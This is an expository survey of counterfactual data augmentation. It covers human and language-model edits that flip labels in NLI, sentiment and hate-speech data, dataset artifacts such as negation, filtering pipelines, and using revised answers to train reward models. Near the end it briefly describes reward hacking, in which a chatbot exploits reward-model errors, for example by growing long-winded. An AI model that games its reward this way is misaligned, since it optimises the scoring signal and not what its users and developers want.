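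Huang and colleagues had found the loss on negation a year earlier, using the test with the added phrase. RoBERTa was less accurate on this test after training on the augmented data than after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. It was also less accurate than after training on the 1,700 seeds alone, even though the augmented data added more than 6,000 correctly labelled pairs. Huang and colleagues speculated that the revisions had amplified a link already present in the seeds, and the counts by Joshi and He support this. But both studies used the revisions that Kaushik and colleagues had collected, so they do not show that other collections have the same problem.

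Relatively few edits seem to have been enough to cause this pattern. When Joshi and He sorted the NLI data by perturbation type, their rules put only 200 of about 6,900 examples in the negation category. Edits of other types may also have introduced negation words.

They also found that, among hypotheses sharing more than 90 percent of their words with the premise, entailment was more common in the augmented data than in the seeds. Minimal editing alone may produce this pattern. In one neutral pair, the hypothesis was that a woman washes dishes in the river while camping, and the premise did not mention camping. A worker turned the pair into an entailment by deleting "while camping", which left a hypothesis made up almost entirely of words from the premise. A hypothesis-only model cannot detect this pattern because it does not see the premise.

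It is less clear that the stronger link to word overlap harms predictions. Joshi and He used HANS, a set of NLI pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. On the pairs where the premise does not entail the hypothesis, models scored below 10 percent whether they had trained on ordinary or augmented data, which leaves little room to measure further harm.

Results on HANS may also exaggerate how much models rely on word overlap. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and tested it on pairs with high overlap but no entailment. It scored 56.2 percent on the pairs from HANS and 93.6 percent on those from MultiNLI. Many HANS sentences depend on grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, so a model can fail on them without relying on overlap.

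Joshi and He blame both patterns on a lack of variety in the edits, but they also see a more basic problem. The label depends on what the sentences mean, but an editor can change the meaning only by changing words, and any such change can create new associations with the label.

### Why editing a copy of the premise gave different results

Bowman and colleagues found that editing could almost eliminate the link between negation and contradiction. In the experiment described earlier, their annotators wrote hypotheses from scratch, edited a copy of the premise, or edited a similar sentence from Wikipedia. The researchers then ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

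PMI = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

They used a smoothed version so that very rare words would not dominate. The table shows each method's four highest-ranked words, with the number of uses under the given label out of all uses.

| Method | Words most closely linked to a label |
|---|---|
| Written from scratch | "never" (contradiction, 231 of 255), "also" (neutral, 64 of 93), "any" (contradiction, 46 of 64), "no" (contradiction, 75 of 116) |
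| Edited from the premise | "years" (neutral, 135 of 239), "ago" (neutral, 17 of 21), "eight" (contradiction, 13 of 15), "refused" (contradiction, 13 of 15) |
| Edited from a similar sentence | "refused" (contradiction, 24 of 28), "hardly" (contradiction, 16 of 17), "later" (neutral, 48 of 77), "also" (neutral, 99 of 178) |

In the edited hypotheses, no strong new association between words and labels replaced the old ones. The only frequent word in that row is "years", and 44 percent of its uses are under other labels. The researchers also saw no clear relation between word overlap and the label in the edited data, though the averages differed slightly. Edited hypotheses had an average of 2.5 words that were not in the premise when they were entailed, 3.3 when contradictory and 4.3 when neutral.

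Several differences in procedure could explain why the two groups of editors left such different patterns:

- **Starting text.** The workers in the study by Kaushik and colleagues revised hypotheses that someone had written to fit a label, so the starting text could already contain artifacts. Nobody had written the Wikipedia premises to fit a label.
- **Size of the edit.** Kaushik's team asked for a small number of changes, and adding "no" is often the shortest way to make a true statement false. Bowman's annotators could change as much as they liked or delete the supplied text.
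- **Subject matter.** SNLI premises describe everyday scenes, while Wikipedia sentences often contain dates, names and quantities that an annotator can change.
- **Feedback.** Bowman's professional annotators regularly received feedback that discouraged systematic patterns. Kaushik's team does not describe similar feedback.

Subject matter and feedback cannot be the whole explanation. The annotators who wrote from scratch also worked with Wikipedia premises and received feedback, yet 91 percent of their uses of "never" were in contradictions. They had received somewhat less feedback, though, because writing from scratch came first.

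Which text annotators edit also matters. In Bowman's study, a RoBERTa model trained on hypotheses alone and tested on MultiNLI scored 52.2 percent with hypotheses written from scratch, 50.7 percent with those edited from a similar sentence, and 39.4 percent with those edited from the premise. This suggests that copying the premise made the most difference in the study. An annotator who starts from the premise can often contradict it by replacing one word, as one did by changing "promote" to "demote".

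The demand for minimal edits may have encouraged negation in Kaushik's data, but neither study tested this by varying the instruction. Bowman and colleagues also did not test their models on negated hypotheses, so they showed an improvement in the data but not in how models handle negation.

### Biased writing as rejection sampling

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give a mathematical account of how such patterns arise and when edits remove them in *Competency Problems*. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label, and only combinations of features do. With two labels, this means that p(y | xᵢ) = 1/2 for every feature xᵢ, such as the presence of a particular word.

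They model biased writing as rejection sampling. A writer draws an example from an unbiased source, in which a given word occurs equally often with both labels. If the word comes with label 0, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws again. Of the examples that contain the word, a half have label 1 and are all kept, while a half have label 0 and survive with probability 1 − r. The share with label 1 is therefore

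p = (1/2) / (1/2 + (1 − r)/2) = 1 / (2 − r)

The share is one half when r = 0 and two-thirds when r = 0.5, and when r = 1 the word occurs only with label 1. The researchers use the model because its results resemble many biases found in real datasets, but they do not suggest that people write this way.

To decide whether a word's observed share p̂ is more than chance, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

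where n is the number of times the word occurs and p₀ is the share expected without bias. If p̂ is two-thirds and p₀ is one half, z is 2 for a word that occurs 36 times and 10 for one that occurs 900 times. SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so many would pass an ordinary significance test by luck. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a strict correction that requires a z of about 5.

Collecting more data by the same biased process makes smaller biases detectable but does not reduce the bias. A word with a share of 52 percent would reach a z of 5 after about 15,600 occurrences. In SNLI, the test flags ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which lean slightly towards neutral, and "there" and "near", which lean towards entailment. A ranking by PMI would place these words far below rarer words with more extreme shares.

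Models appear to learn such slight biases. The researchers gave single words to an SNLI-trained version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They caution that a single word is an unnatural input and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

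### How often an edit should flip the label

Gardner and colleagues describe editing with two more probabilities. The edit sensitivity s of a word is how often the label changes in edited examples that contain the word. The other probability, e, is the chance that the editor inserted the word, given that it is in the edited text. The share of edited examples with the word that have label 1 is then

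p = [1 − r(s − es + e/2)] / (2 − r)

This equals one half only if the original data has no bias (r = 0), edits flip the label half the time (s = 1/2), or the editor inserted every occurrence of the word (e = 1). The researchers consider the last option nonsensical for real text, since it would mean adding every missing word to every example. They therefore recommend flipping the label in about half of the edits.

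The formula describes the edited examples alone, but augmented data also includes the seeds. This changes the best value of s. Suppose r is 0.5, so two-thirds of the seeds containing a word have label 1, and editors always leave the word in place, so e is 0. The table shows the percentage of examples containing the word that have label 1.

| Edits that flip the label | Seeds | Revisions | Both together |
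|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Half | 66.7 | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| All | 66.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

If every edit flips the label, the bias in the revisions cancels the bias in the seeds when the two sets are combined, as in the earlier example with "horror". Flipping only half the labels removes the bias from the revisions, but the combined data keeps the seeds' bias. The advice to flip half the labels therefore suits revisions used alone, but combining them with the seeds requires every edit to flip the label.

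Inserted words do not cancel in this way, because the matching seed does not contain them. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two labels, and that "no" occurs in 60 seeds, 40 of them contradictions. The table shows how many seeds and revisions contain "no" as editing habits are added one at a time.

| What editors do | Contradictions | Others | Share of contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 40 | 20 | 67% |
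| They flip every label and keep "no" | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| They also insert "no" in 30 new contradictions | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| They also delete "no" when undoing 30 of the 40 original contradictions | 90 | 30 | 75% |

Together, insertions and deletions make "no" a stronger clue to contradiction than it was in the seed examples, as Joshi and He observed for negation. The formula from Gardner and colleagues misses this because it assumes that the features, the edits to them and the label changes are all independent. Under that assumption, half of the inserted "no"s would end up in contradictions, but editors insert "no" because they want a contradiction. Gardner and colleagues call their assumptions very strong, say that no human editing of text could realistically satisfy them, and offer their result as a guideline.

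They also measured edit sensitivity in two of the contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues published in 2020. For the yes/no questions in BoolQ, the median sensitivity across words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were biased towards "yes", but almost none in the edited questions showed a significant bias. At this sensitivity, with r = 0.5 and no insertions, the formula predicts a share of 52 percent, which is close to balance. For IMDb film reviews, the median was 1.00, and the edited reviews had about as many biased words as the originals.

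These results fit the theory, but they do not mean that the film-review edits would make worse training data. The researchers examined originals and edits separately, and at a sensitivity of 1 the biases of unedited words should cancel in the combined data.

Gardner and colleagues recommend monitoring both edit sensitivity and word statistics during data collection. Hiring more writers averages out word preferences that differ between them, but not habits that most of them share. This may explain how a link between "no" and contradiction could grow in data from hundreds of workers. The researchers also suggest using pictures as prompts, or giving writers random words to include, so that the instructions and source texts influence their wording less.

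Some automatic methods try to correct these patterns. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a program that finds the two-word phrases most closely linked to a label and has a language model edit premises so that each phrase also appears with a conflicting label. Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, repeat their automatic edits because one round can leave unwanted information in the data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of chatbot answers marked as ties, because an edit that improves an answer may also change irrelevant features.

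### Whether "amazing" is an artifact

*Competency Problems* treats every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive reviews. The word can be sarcastic or negated, and a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues accept that using the correlation helps a system that only has to classify film reviews accurately. They object to it when the aim is to build or test a system that understands how language expresses sentiment.

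Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that removing all such correlations is neither sufficient nor desirable. To show that it is insufficient, they use a training set of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once under each label, so the set meets the standard. A model can still memorise that "very good" is positive and then misjudge "not very good".

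Balancing pairs of words as well would only move the problem to longer phrases. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave a model nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate length would be useful.

They argue against the goal itself because people rely on default meanings when context is missing. Someone who hears that a friend received a gift assumes the friend is pleased, though the gift may have been unwelcome. A model without such defaults would have no basis for guessing when the text is ambiguous. They suggest that models should learn constructions such as negation and sarcasm, and abstain or ask for clarification when the context is insufficient.

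Eisenstein adds that real data will almost never meet the standard. In the restaurant example, praise would have to be equally common for pizza and sushi, and customers would have to use negated phrases exactly half the time, whatever their opinion. A larger vocabulary and grammar would add many more conditions. Eisenstein thinks some correlations are more likely to fail than others. Diners elsewhere may well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as a negative word.

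"Amazing" is one of the words that workers most often inserted when they made negative reviews positive. Inserting it adds an artifact under the competency standard, but under the causal definition used by Kaushik and colleagues, the word is part of what makes the new label correct, so a model should learn it. The causal definition is more useful for classifying reviews from new sources, because evaluative words keep most of their meaning in those reviews.

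The defence of "amazing" applies less well to negation in NLI, because "amazing" usually reflects the reviewer's opinion, while "no" in a hypothesis doesn't indicate the label without the premise. How often negated hypotheses are contradictions depends on which hypotheses people choose to write. A model still needs the word to determine the meaning, and Joshi and colleagues found that removing such features from a model's internal representations substantially lowered its accuracy. Revisions would therefore have to include negated hypotheses under all three labels to teach a model to read the negation together with the premise.

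## Revisions written by language models

A language model can revise a text for far less money than a person. Kaushik's team paid $0.65 for each human revision in 2019. In 2023, Sen and colleagues had ChatGPT write three revisions of each of 13,535 messages from datasets on sexism and hate speech, and also used it to label about 102,000 test messages. This cost $162.22 in total, so each revision cost at most 0.4 cents, less than 1 percent of the human price.

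Cheap revisions are only useful if their new labels are correct. Most automatic methods follow roughly the same steps:

1. Choose the texts to revise and the words to change in each.
2. Generate new wording to fit a different label.
3. Check that the new label is correct.
4. Discard revisions with other faults, such as text copied from the instructions.
5. Train a classifier on the remaining revisions, usually together with their seeds.

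A human editor does the first three steps at once, because someone who understands why a review is negative also knows what to change and when to stop editing. A program that does the steps separately can make a different mistake at each step.

### From antonyms to looser rewrites

Wang and Culotta's method, published in 2021, finds the words that seem to determine a label and replaces them with antonyms. *NeuroCounterfactuals* gives two examples of how this can fail. One reviewer finds a film so watered down "that it's amazing they had the guts" to call it *Wuthering Heights*. Changing "amazing" to "unimpressive" left the review negative. Another reviewer writes "Unfortunately I had to rent a Dreamcast" to play a game, but can't wait to buy it for another console. The program changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", and the review stayed positive. In both cases, the program replaced an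 emotional word that did not express the reviewer's opinion of the film or game. Adding such texts to the training data with flipped labels adds mislabelled examples.

Many programs choose which words to change by examining a trained classifier. For example, *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model* (2025) uses the classifier's attention weights. The earlier experiments with random words suggest that attention is an unreliable guide to which words matter. A biased classifier can also make the data worse. If it relies on "horror" to predict a negative label, a program may change the word to "romantic" and label the result positive. The new pair then strengthens the association that revised examples are supposed to remove.

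Polyjuice, also from 2021, is a version of the language model GPT-2 that takes a code for the kind of edit to make, such as adding a negation. The code does not specify a new label, so someone has to label the edited text afterwards. Sen and colleagues cite figures from Polyjuice's creators showing that 40 to 63 percent of its edits leave the label unchanged, depending on the task.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) selects which words to keep rather than which to change. A program finds the words and phrases in the original text that match entries in ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts. These are mostly nouns, such as "movie" or "plot devices", and rarely express an opinion. A version of GPT-2 trained only on sentences with the opposite sentiment then writes a new text that has to include them. In one example, the original writer could not wait to buy a game, and the rewrite reads "can't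 recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

This avoids having to find the decisive word, but the rewrite can change the subject. One positive rewrite of the *Wuthering Heights* complaint praises the talents of Jean Renoir, whom the original never mentions. The method was also too slow for whole reviews, so the researchers applied it to single sentences. *CREST*, which masks decisive words and fills the gaps, stays closer to the original but depends on a classifier to choose the words.

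### Writing too many edits and filtering them

Larger language models made it possible to specify the new label in the prompt. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to revise premises from SNLI. A parser split each premise into phrases, and GPT-3 replaced one phrase at a time to make the hypothesis true, false or possible. The researchers could not know in advance which phrase would flip the label, so they tried every phrase and filtered the results for successful edits.

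Simple rules removed outputs that repeated the prompt, shared too many words with the hypothesis or used negation as a shortcut. A second language model, already trained on natural language inference (NLI), then acted as a "teacher". For a premise P, its revision P′, a hypothesis H and the new label l′, the researchers calculated

Δ = p(l′ | P′, H) − p(l′ | P, H)

If the teacher's probability for "contradiction" rises from 5 to 90 percent, Δ is 0.85, which is good evidence that the edit worked. A rise from 30 to 45 percent is much weaker evidence.

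However, the filter passes on the teacher's mistakes. Suppose GPT-3 writes 1,000 edits and 600 of them have the correct new label. If the teacher accepts 540 of the correct edits and 80 of the wrong ones, the share of correct labels rises from 60 to 87 percent. But if the teacher associates "not" with contradiction, most of the 80 wrong edits could be sentences that contain "not" but aren't contradictions. The errors would be fewer but more systematic, and a classifier could learn them as a rule. The ban on negation shortcuts guards against this particular case, but only because researchers already knew about that shortcut.

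Chen and colleagues had three crowd workers label each pair in a sample of 510 edits from *DISCO*, and compared the results with those for the human revisions Kaushik's team collected. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the majority chose the intended new label.

| Change of label | Human edits | *DISCO* |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment to contradiction | 86.4 | 78.5 |
| Neutral to contradiction | 86.1 | 76.2 |
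| Entailment to neutral | 82.4 | 82.7 |
| Contradiction to neutral | 73.4 | 75.8 |
| Neutral to entailment | 84.3 | 85.5 |
| Contradiction to entailment | 82.3 | 92.4 |
| Average | 82.6 | 83.1 |

The difference between the averages is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The human edits had already passed a check, so their score of 82.6 percent also reflects how often people disagree about NLI labels. GPT-3 did worse only on contradictions. Chen and colleagues note that people often write contradictions using simple devices such as negation, which reliably flip the label but create the artifact that Joshi and He found in the same data.

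These figures describe *DISCO*'s edits after filtering, so they show that the whole pipeline can match human editors at flipping labels, but not that GPT-3 can do so alone.

Chen and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-large on several datasets. The first two tests in the next table use MultiNLI pairs that are hard to classify from the hypothesis alone. QNLI uses pairs made from a question-answering dataset, and HANS, mentioned earlier, uses pairs with high word overlap. Tailor is an older program that can make only certain kinds of edit. All scores are percentages.

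| Training data | Pairs | MultiNLI, same genres as its training data | MultiNLI, other genres | QNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random SNLI sample | 100,000 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 73.4 | 65.8 |
| Sample and Tailor edits | 192,457 | 64.1 | 65.7 | 71.4 | 55.8 |
| Sample and human edits | 108,330 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 72.8 | 65.5 |
| Sample and *DISCO* data | 165,418 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 70.1 |
| *DISCO* data alone | 75,000 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

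The *DISCO* data improved every score, while the human edits made little difference. However, *DISCO* added nearly eight times as many examples, so the comparison shows the advantage of being able to produce many edits, but not that each one is better than a human edit. The Tailor row shows the risk of adding many poor edits, which lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by more than 13 points.

The last row is the strongest result, because a smaller training set produced better scores than 100,000 ordinary pairs on all four tests. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of seeds rather than the edits. Chen and colleagues chose seeds from pairs that an earlier method had identified as ambiguous, because research had suggested that such pairs make models more robust. They drew the comparison sample at random and did not test the ambiguous seeds without edits.

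Another possibility is that the classifier benefited from GPT-3's knowledge of language, whatever form the examples took. WANLI, a dataset of new NLI pairs that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled, allows a rough comparison. A classifier trained on its 102,885 pairs scored 76.1 and 76.3 percent on the MultiNLI tests, about 3 points below one trained on *DISCO* alone. But it scored 81.1 percent on QNLI, 2 points above the *DISCO* classifier, and 89.4 percent on HANS, almost 19 points above it. So edits of existing premises were not consistently better than new pairs from the same generator.

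### Human and machine edits in equal numbers

Kaushik and colleagues had earlier compared human revisions with the output of four style-transfer programs, which try to change a text's sentiment while preserving its content. They added either the human revisions or a program's output to the same original film reviews, keeping the number of examples equal. The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and lists the programs by year of publication.

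| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals and human revisions | 83.3 | 82.8 | 86.6 |
| Originals and style transfer (2017) | 78.4 | 79.2 | 84.7 |
| Originals and style transfer (2018) | 61.8 | 62.7 | 77.1 |
| Originals and style transfer (2019) | 77.2 | 72.5 | 84.5 |
| Originals and style transfer (2020) | 71.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 |
| Originals only, same total | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.3 |

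Human revisions beat style transfer by 4.9 to 21.5 points on Amazon and by 1.9 to 9.5 on Yelp. With the study's three other classifiers, human revisions also did better in every comparison. In the figures Kaushik and colleagues report, style transfer gave better results than training on originals alone in only 8 of 48 comparisons, 6 of them on Twitter, though they write that it often did. Two of those 6 involve BERT's score of 72.6 percent, which is probably too low, as explained earlier. In most cases, the style transfer programs' output was worse training data than additional ordinary reviews.

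In 2023, Sen and colleagues compared revisions written by two instruction-following models, ChatGPT and the much smaller Flan-T5, with revisions from Polyjuice, an earlier program, and from human editors. They trained classifiers on equal amounts of data from each source and tested them on three outside datasets for sexism and four for hate speech, as well as HateCheck. Revisions made up a quarter of the training data for sexism and half of it for hate speech.

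Human revisions gave the best results for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine revisions did best for sexism. ChatGPT's revisions came close to the human ones, while those by Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did poorly. Significance tests on five training runs confirmed the advantage of human revisions over ChatGPT's for hate speech in all five runs, and the advantage of the mixture over ChatGPT's for sexism in four.

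The programs also differed in how much they changed the seeds. The similarity scores in the table measure how close a revision is in meaning to its seed, and a score of 1 means the meanings are the same.

| Editor | Tokens changed, sexism | Tokens changed, hate speech | Similarity, sexism | Similarity, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
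| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Small edits often failed to flip the label. Flan-T5 changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which replaces one stereotype with another. Two of the researchers judged 100 edits by each program for each task. Across all the programs, 57 percent of the sexism edits and 70 percent of the hate speech edits had not flipped the label. ChatGPT's failure rates were 14 and 42 percent, so Flan-T5 and Polyjuice must have averaged about 79 and 84 percent.

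Sen and colleagues nevertheless gave every machine revision the opposite label to its seed, to test a process with no human checking. People had checked the human revisions, so the comparison is between checked human edits and unchecked machine edits. At ChatGPT's failure rate, about a fifth of all the labels in its hate-speech training set would have been wrong, but ChatGPT still came second. Removing those errors might close much of the gap, but the researchers did not test this.

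Some of the errors came from refusals. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to turn a harmless message into a hateful one, it sometimes returned an apology and a request for kinder communication. They filtered out standard refusals, but some still entered the training data with the label "hate".

Human checks would also raise the price of machine edits. One check cost Kaushik's team $0.15, almost 40 times as much as a ChatGPT edit. With checking, each accepted edit would cost about $0.18 at the 86 percent pass rate for sexism and about $0.27 at the 58 percent rate for hate speech. A human revision with one check costs $0.80, so machine editing would still be cheaper, but by a factor of three to four and a half instead of more than 100.

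The evidence on hate speech is mixed. *Inclusive Counterfactual Generation* reports that classifiers trained with ChatGPT's revisions can outperform human-based methods. The paper argues that minimal human edits can leave offensive content in a message that is now labelled "not hateful". ChatGPT's longer edits may avoid this, though they preserve less of the original. *Enhancing Hate Speech Classifiers through a Gradient-assisted Counterfactual Text Generation Strategy* (2025) describes a trade-off between controlling the label and preserving the original meaning. Its method steers revisions towards the new label and accepts only those above a minimum similarity to the original. The method gave the best F1 score on two of three test sets.

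### Edits aimed at known artifacts

Recent methods often begin with a specific suspected shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, the 2025 paper on two-word phrases mentioned earlier, scores each phrase w for each label l by

log(count(w, l)) · log(P(l | w) / P(l))

The first factor favours common phrases, but the logarithm keeps very common ones such as "in the" from dominating. "Nobody is" ranks first for contradiction because all 1,784 of its occurrences in SNLI's training data have that label.

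In pairs containing one of the 20 highest-ranked phrases, GPT-5 mini edited the premise but not the hypothesis. In one contradiction pair, it changed a dog that "jumps to catch" a toy to one that "swims underwater" to catch it, which made the hypothesis true. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each edit, and a pair entered the dataset only if both approved. This produced 14,631 revisions for training.

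The classifier was ELECTRA-Small, a small model related to BERT. Further training on the seeds and revisions alone raised its consistency on edited pairs from 63.5 to 81.0 percent but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 89.4 to 84.1 percent. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary pairs, randomly resampled for each pass through the data, gave the same consistency and recovered most of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 88.4 percent.

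The gain in consistency is harder to interpret because the same process created the 468 test pairs. The classifier may have learned to ignore phrases like "nobody is", or it may have learned how GPT-5 mini edits premises. GPT-5 mini was also one of the two judges of its own edits. The paper does not test on another source, compare with human edits, or report a flip rate, an average edit length or a cost.

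The method also never changes a label to "neutral". It turns neutral pairs into entailments or contradictions, and it turns entailments into contradictions and vice versa. The edits therefore remove one imbalance but introduce another, since only one in six examples in the combined test set is neutral.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses label-preserving edits to test whether a classifier uses a pattern associated with a label, since the association alone does not prove that it does. A language model suggests patterns, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and writes a short program for each one that checks whether a text contains it. The researchers keep the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. GPT-4o then edits an example to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The program checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model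 from another company, checks the label. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.

If removing the pattern lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by a statistically significant average of more than 3 points, the researchers conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns found in MultiNLI, and RoBERTa relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", although it made the odds of contradiction ten times as high. A team that chose its edits by the strength of the association might have wasted effort on this pattern.

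In a manual check, 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can also change other properties of the text, and that removing several patterns at once overstates the effect of each.

They then used the confirmed patterns to rebalance or reweight the ordinary training data. The edits only helped decide which associations to correct and were not added to the data. The best of these methods raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 65.0 percent, and RoBERTa's from 74.5 to 78.6 percent.

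The same test found no shortcuts in sentiment classifiers, although 13 sentiment-related patterns had enough examples to test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right result because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. But the edits had to keep the sentiment, so GPT-4o probably replaced one favourable word with another, and a classifier that merely counts favourable words could pass this test.

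### Edits at test time

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, leave the trained model alone and edit its inputs. One of their tasks is to decide whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the shortcut. Claude Opus writes a male and a female version of each biography, the classifier scores both, and the method averages the results:

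f(x) = Σₛ wₛ(x) · M(x with shortcut value s)

M is the classifier's probability for one occupation and the weights wₛ add up to 1. Under the researchers' assumptions, the shortcut shifts the classifier's log-odds by a constant:

λ(s) = log [P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0)]

In their main experiment, 95 percent of the training biographies for one occupation had one gender, compared with 5 percent for the other occupation. The classifier's odds are therefore 19 times too high for one gender and 19 times too low for the other. If the job description alone supports a probability of 50 percent, the classifier gives 95 percent for the version with one gender and 5 percent for the version with the other, and a simple average restores 50. If the job description supports 80 percent, the two scores are 98.7 and 17.4 percent, which average to 58. That is too low, but this biography still ranks above the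 first one. Matton and colleagues prove that averaging with any fixed weights preserves the correct ranking.

Their other task is to judge solutions to mathematics problems when the user has added an opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct". Simple rules are enough to make these edits. The table gives average results for six language models trained on data with a strong shortcut and tested on data that reversed it. Each score is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

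| Method | Mathematics | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Simple average over edits | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| Weights chosen with diagnostic tests | 0.725 | 0.930 |
| Training on balanced data instead | 0.688 | 0.938 |

Without edits, the models ranked most examples in the wrong order. Averaging corrected this about as well as training on balanced data, without needing labels or access to the model's weights. On models without this special training, the simple average raised the score from 0.113 to 0.609 in mathematics. For occupations, where the original shortcut was weaker, it raised the score only from 0.762 to 0.792.

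The method works only if someone knows the shortcut and all its possible values in advance, which label-flipping edits do not require. It also needs several predictions for every input, and the proofs assume that the editor changes nothing except the shortcut.

### What the edit no longer records

Language models can now flip NLI labels almost as well as human editors, at least when a filter removes the failures. On hate speech, ChatGPT failed 42 percent of the time, but that was a 2023 model, and current models would probably do better. It is less certain that model-written edits are now as good as human ones for training. The 2025 and 2026 methods described here show that model-written edits can expose and reduce particular shortcuts, but the reported results don't include a comparison with an equal number of human edits.

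The models that write the edits may also be able to classify the texts themselves. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT, given a few labeled examples in the prompt, often outperformed the classifiers trained on revisions. Its accuracy fell sharply on a recent sexism dataset, so some of the older test sets may have been in its training data. If a current model can label texts reliably, revised examples are mainly useful for training a smaller model that costs less to run.

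A human revision records what a person thought mattered to the label, which the label alone does not show. In *DISCO*, GPT-3 tries edits to every phrase, and the edits are filtered using a teacher model's probabilities. Both models learned from large collections of human writing, so their choices are not arbitrary. But the teacher also learned from NLI datasets that contain artifacts, and the new classifier is trained on the edits the teacher accepted.

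The generator's recurring wording also enters the training data. Sen and colleagues list the five hateful revisions that were easiest for their classifier to learn. ChatGPT wrote all five, and each contains the word "filthy". One calls the coronavirus a filthy disease, which does not attack any group of people. A classifier trained on many such revisions could learn that "filthy" indicates hate speech. A single model can repeat the same wording in every revision, whereas individual preferences average out across many human editors.

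Varied text can still contain words that appear with only one label. Chen and colleagues measured how much the texts in each dataset repeat one another's wording and found a score of 0.23 for *DISCO* and 0.79 for the human edits, where lower means more varied. The human dataset contains several revisions of each seed, which may explain part of the gap. The measure ignores labels, so it could miss a word like "filthy" that appears in otherwise different sentences but always with the same label. Counting words separately for each label would detect this pattern.

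Having people check machine edits corrects wrong labels but recovers only part of the lost information. A checker who approves an edit confirms that the new label fits the new text, but not which words they would have changed themselves or whether the words the model left unchanged matter.

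## Revised answers as training pairs for reward models

A reward model scores how good an answer to a prompt is. Developers use the scores to train chatbots, and a chatbot can learn to exploit any mistake in them, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers, the chatbot becomes long-winded. Reward models learn from pairs of answers, so an answer and its minimally revised version can serve as training data without reformatting.

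### How a reward model learns from pairs

Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one, which comes from a person or from a language model acting as a judge. Many reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the model gives the answers scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that the first is better is

P = σ(s₁ − s₂) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

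When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 percent chance that either one is preferred. When one leads by 1, its predicted chance is 73 percent. Training minimises −log σ(s_w − s_l), where s_w is the score of the preferred answer and s_l is the score of the other, which raises s_w relative to s_l.

A preference label doesn't show what made one answer better. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference between two answers into the behaviour people want, shallow features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. Two separately written answers usually differ in all three.

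Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, counted shallow features in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair was a list, annotators preferred the list 65.5 percent of the time. A reward model whose only input was whether each answer was a list would fit these labels best by adding log(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, to a list's score.

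To see what revisions change, suppose a simple model scores answers by a weighted sum of their correctness and length, with both weights starting at zero.

| Pair | Difference in correctness | Difference in length | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate answers | 1 | 1 | Both weights rise equally |
| An answer and its minimal revision | 1 | 0 | Only the weight on correctness rises |
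| A long and a short answer, labelled a tie | 0 | 1 | The weight on length stays at or returns to zero |

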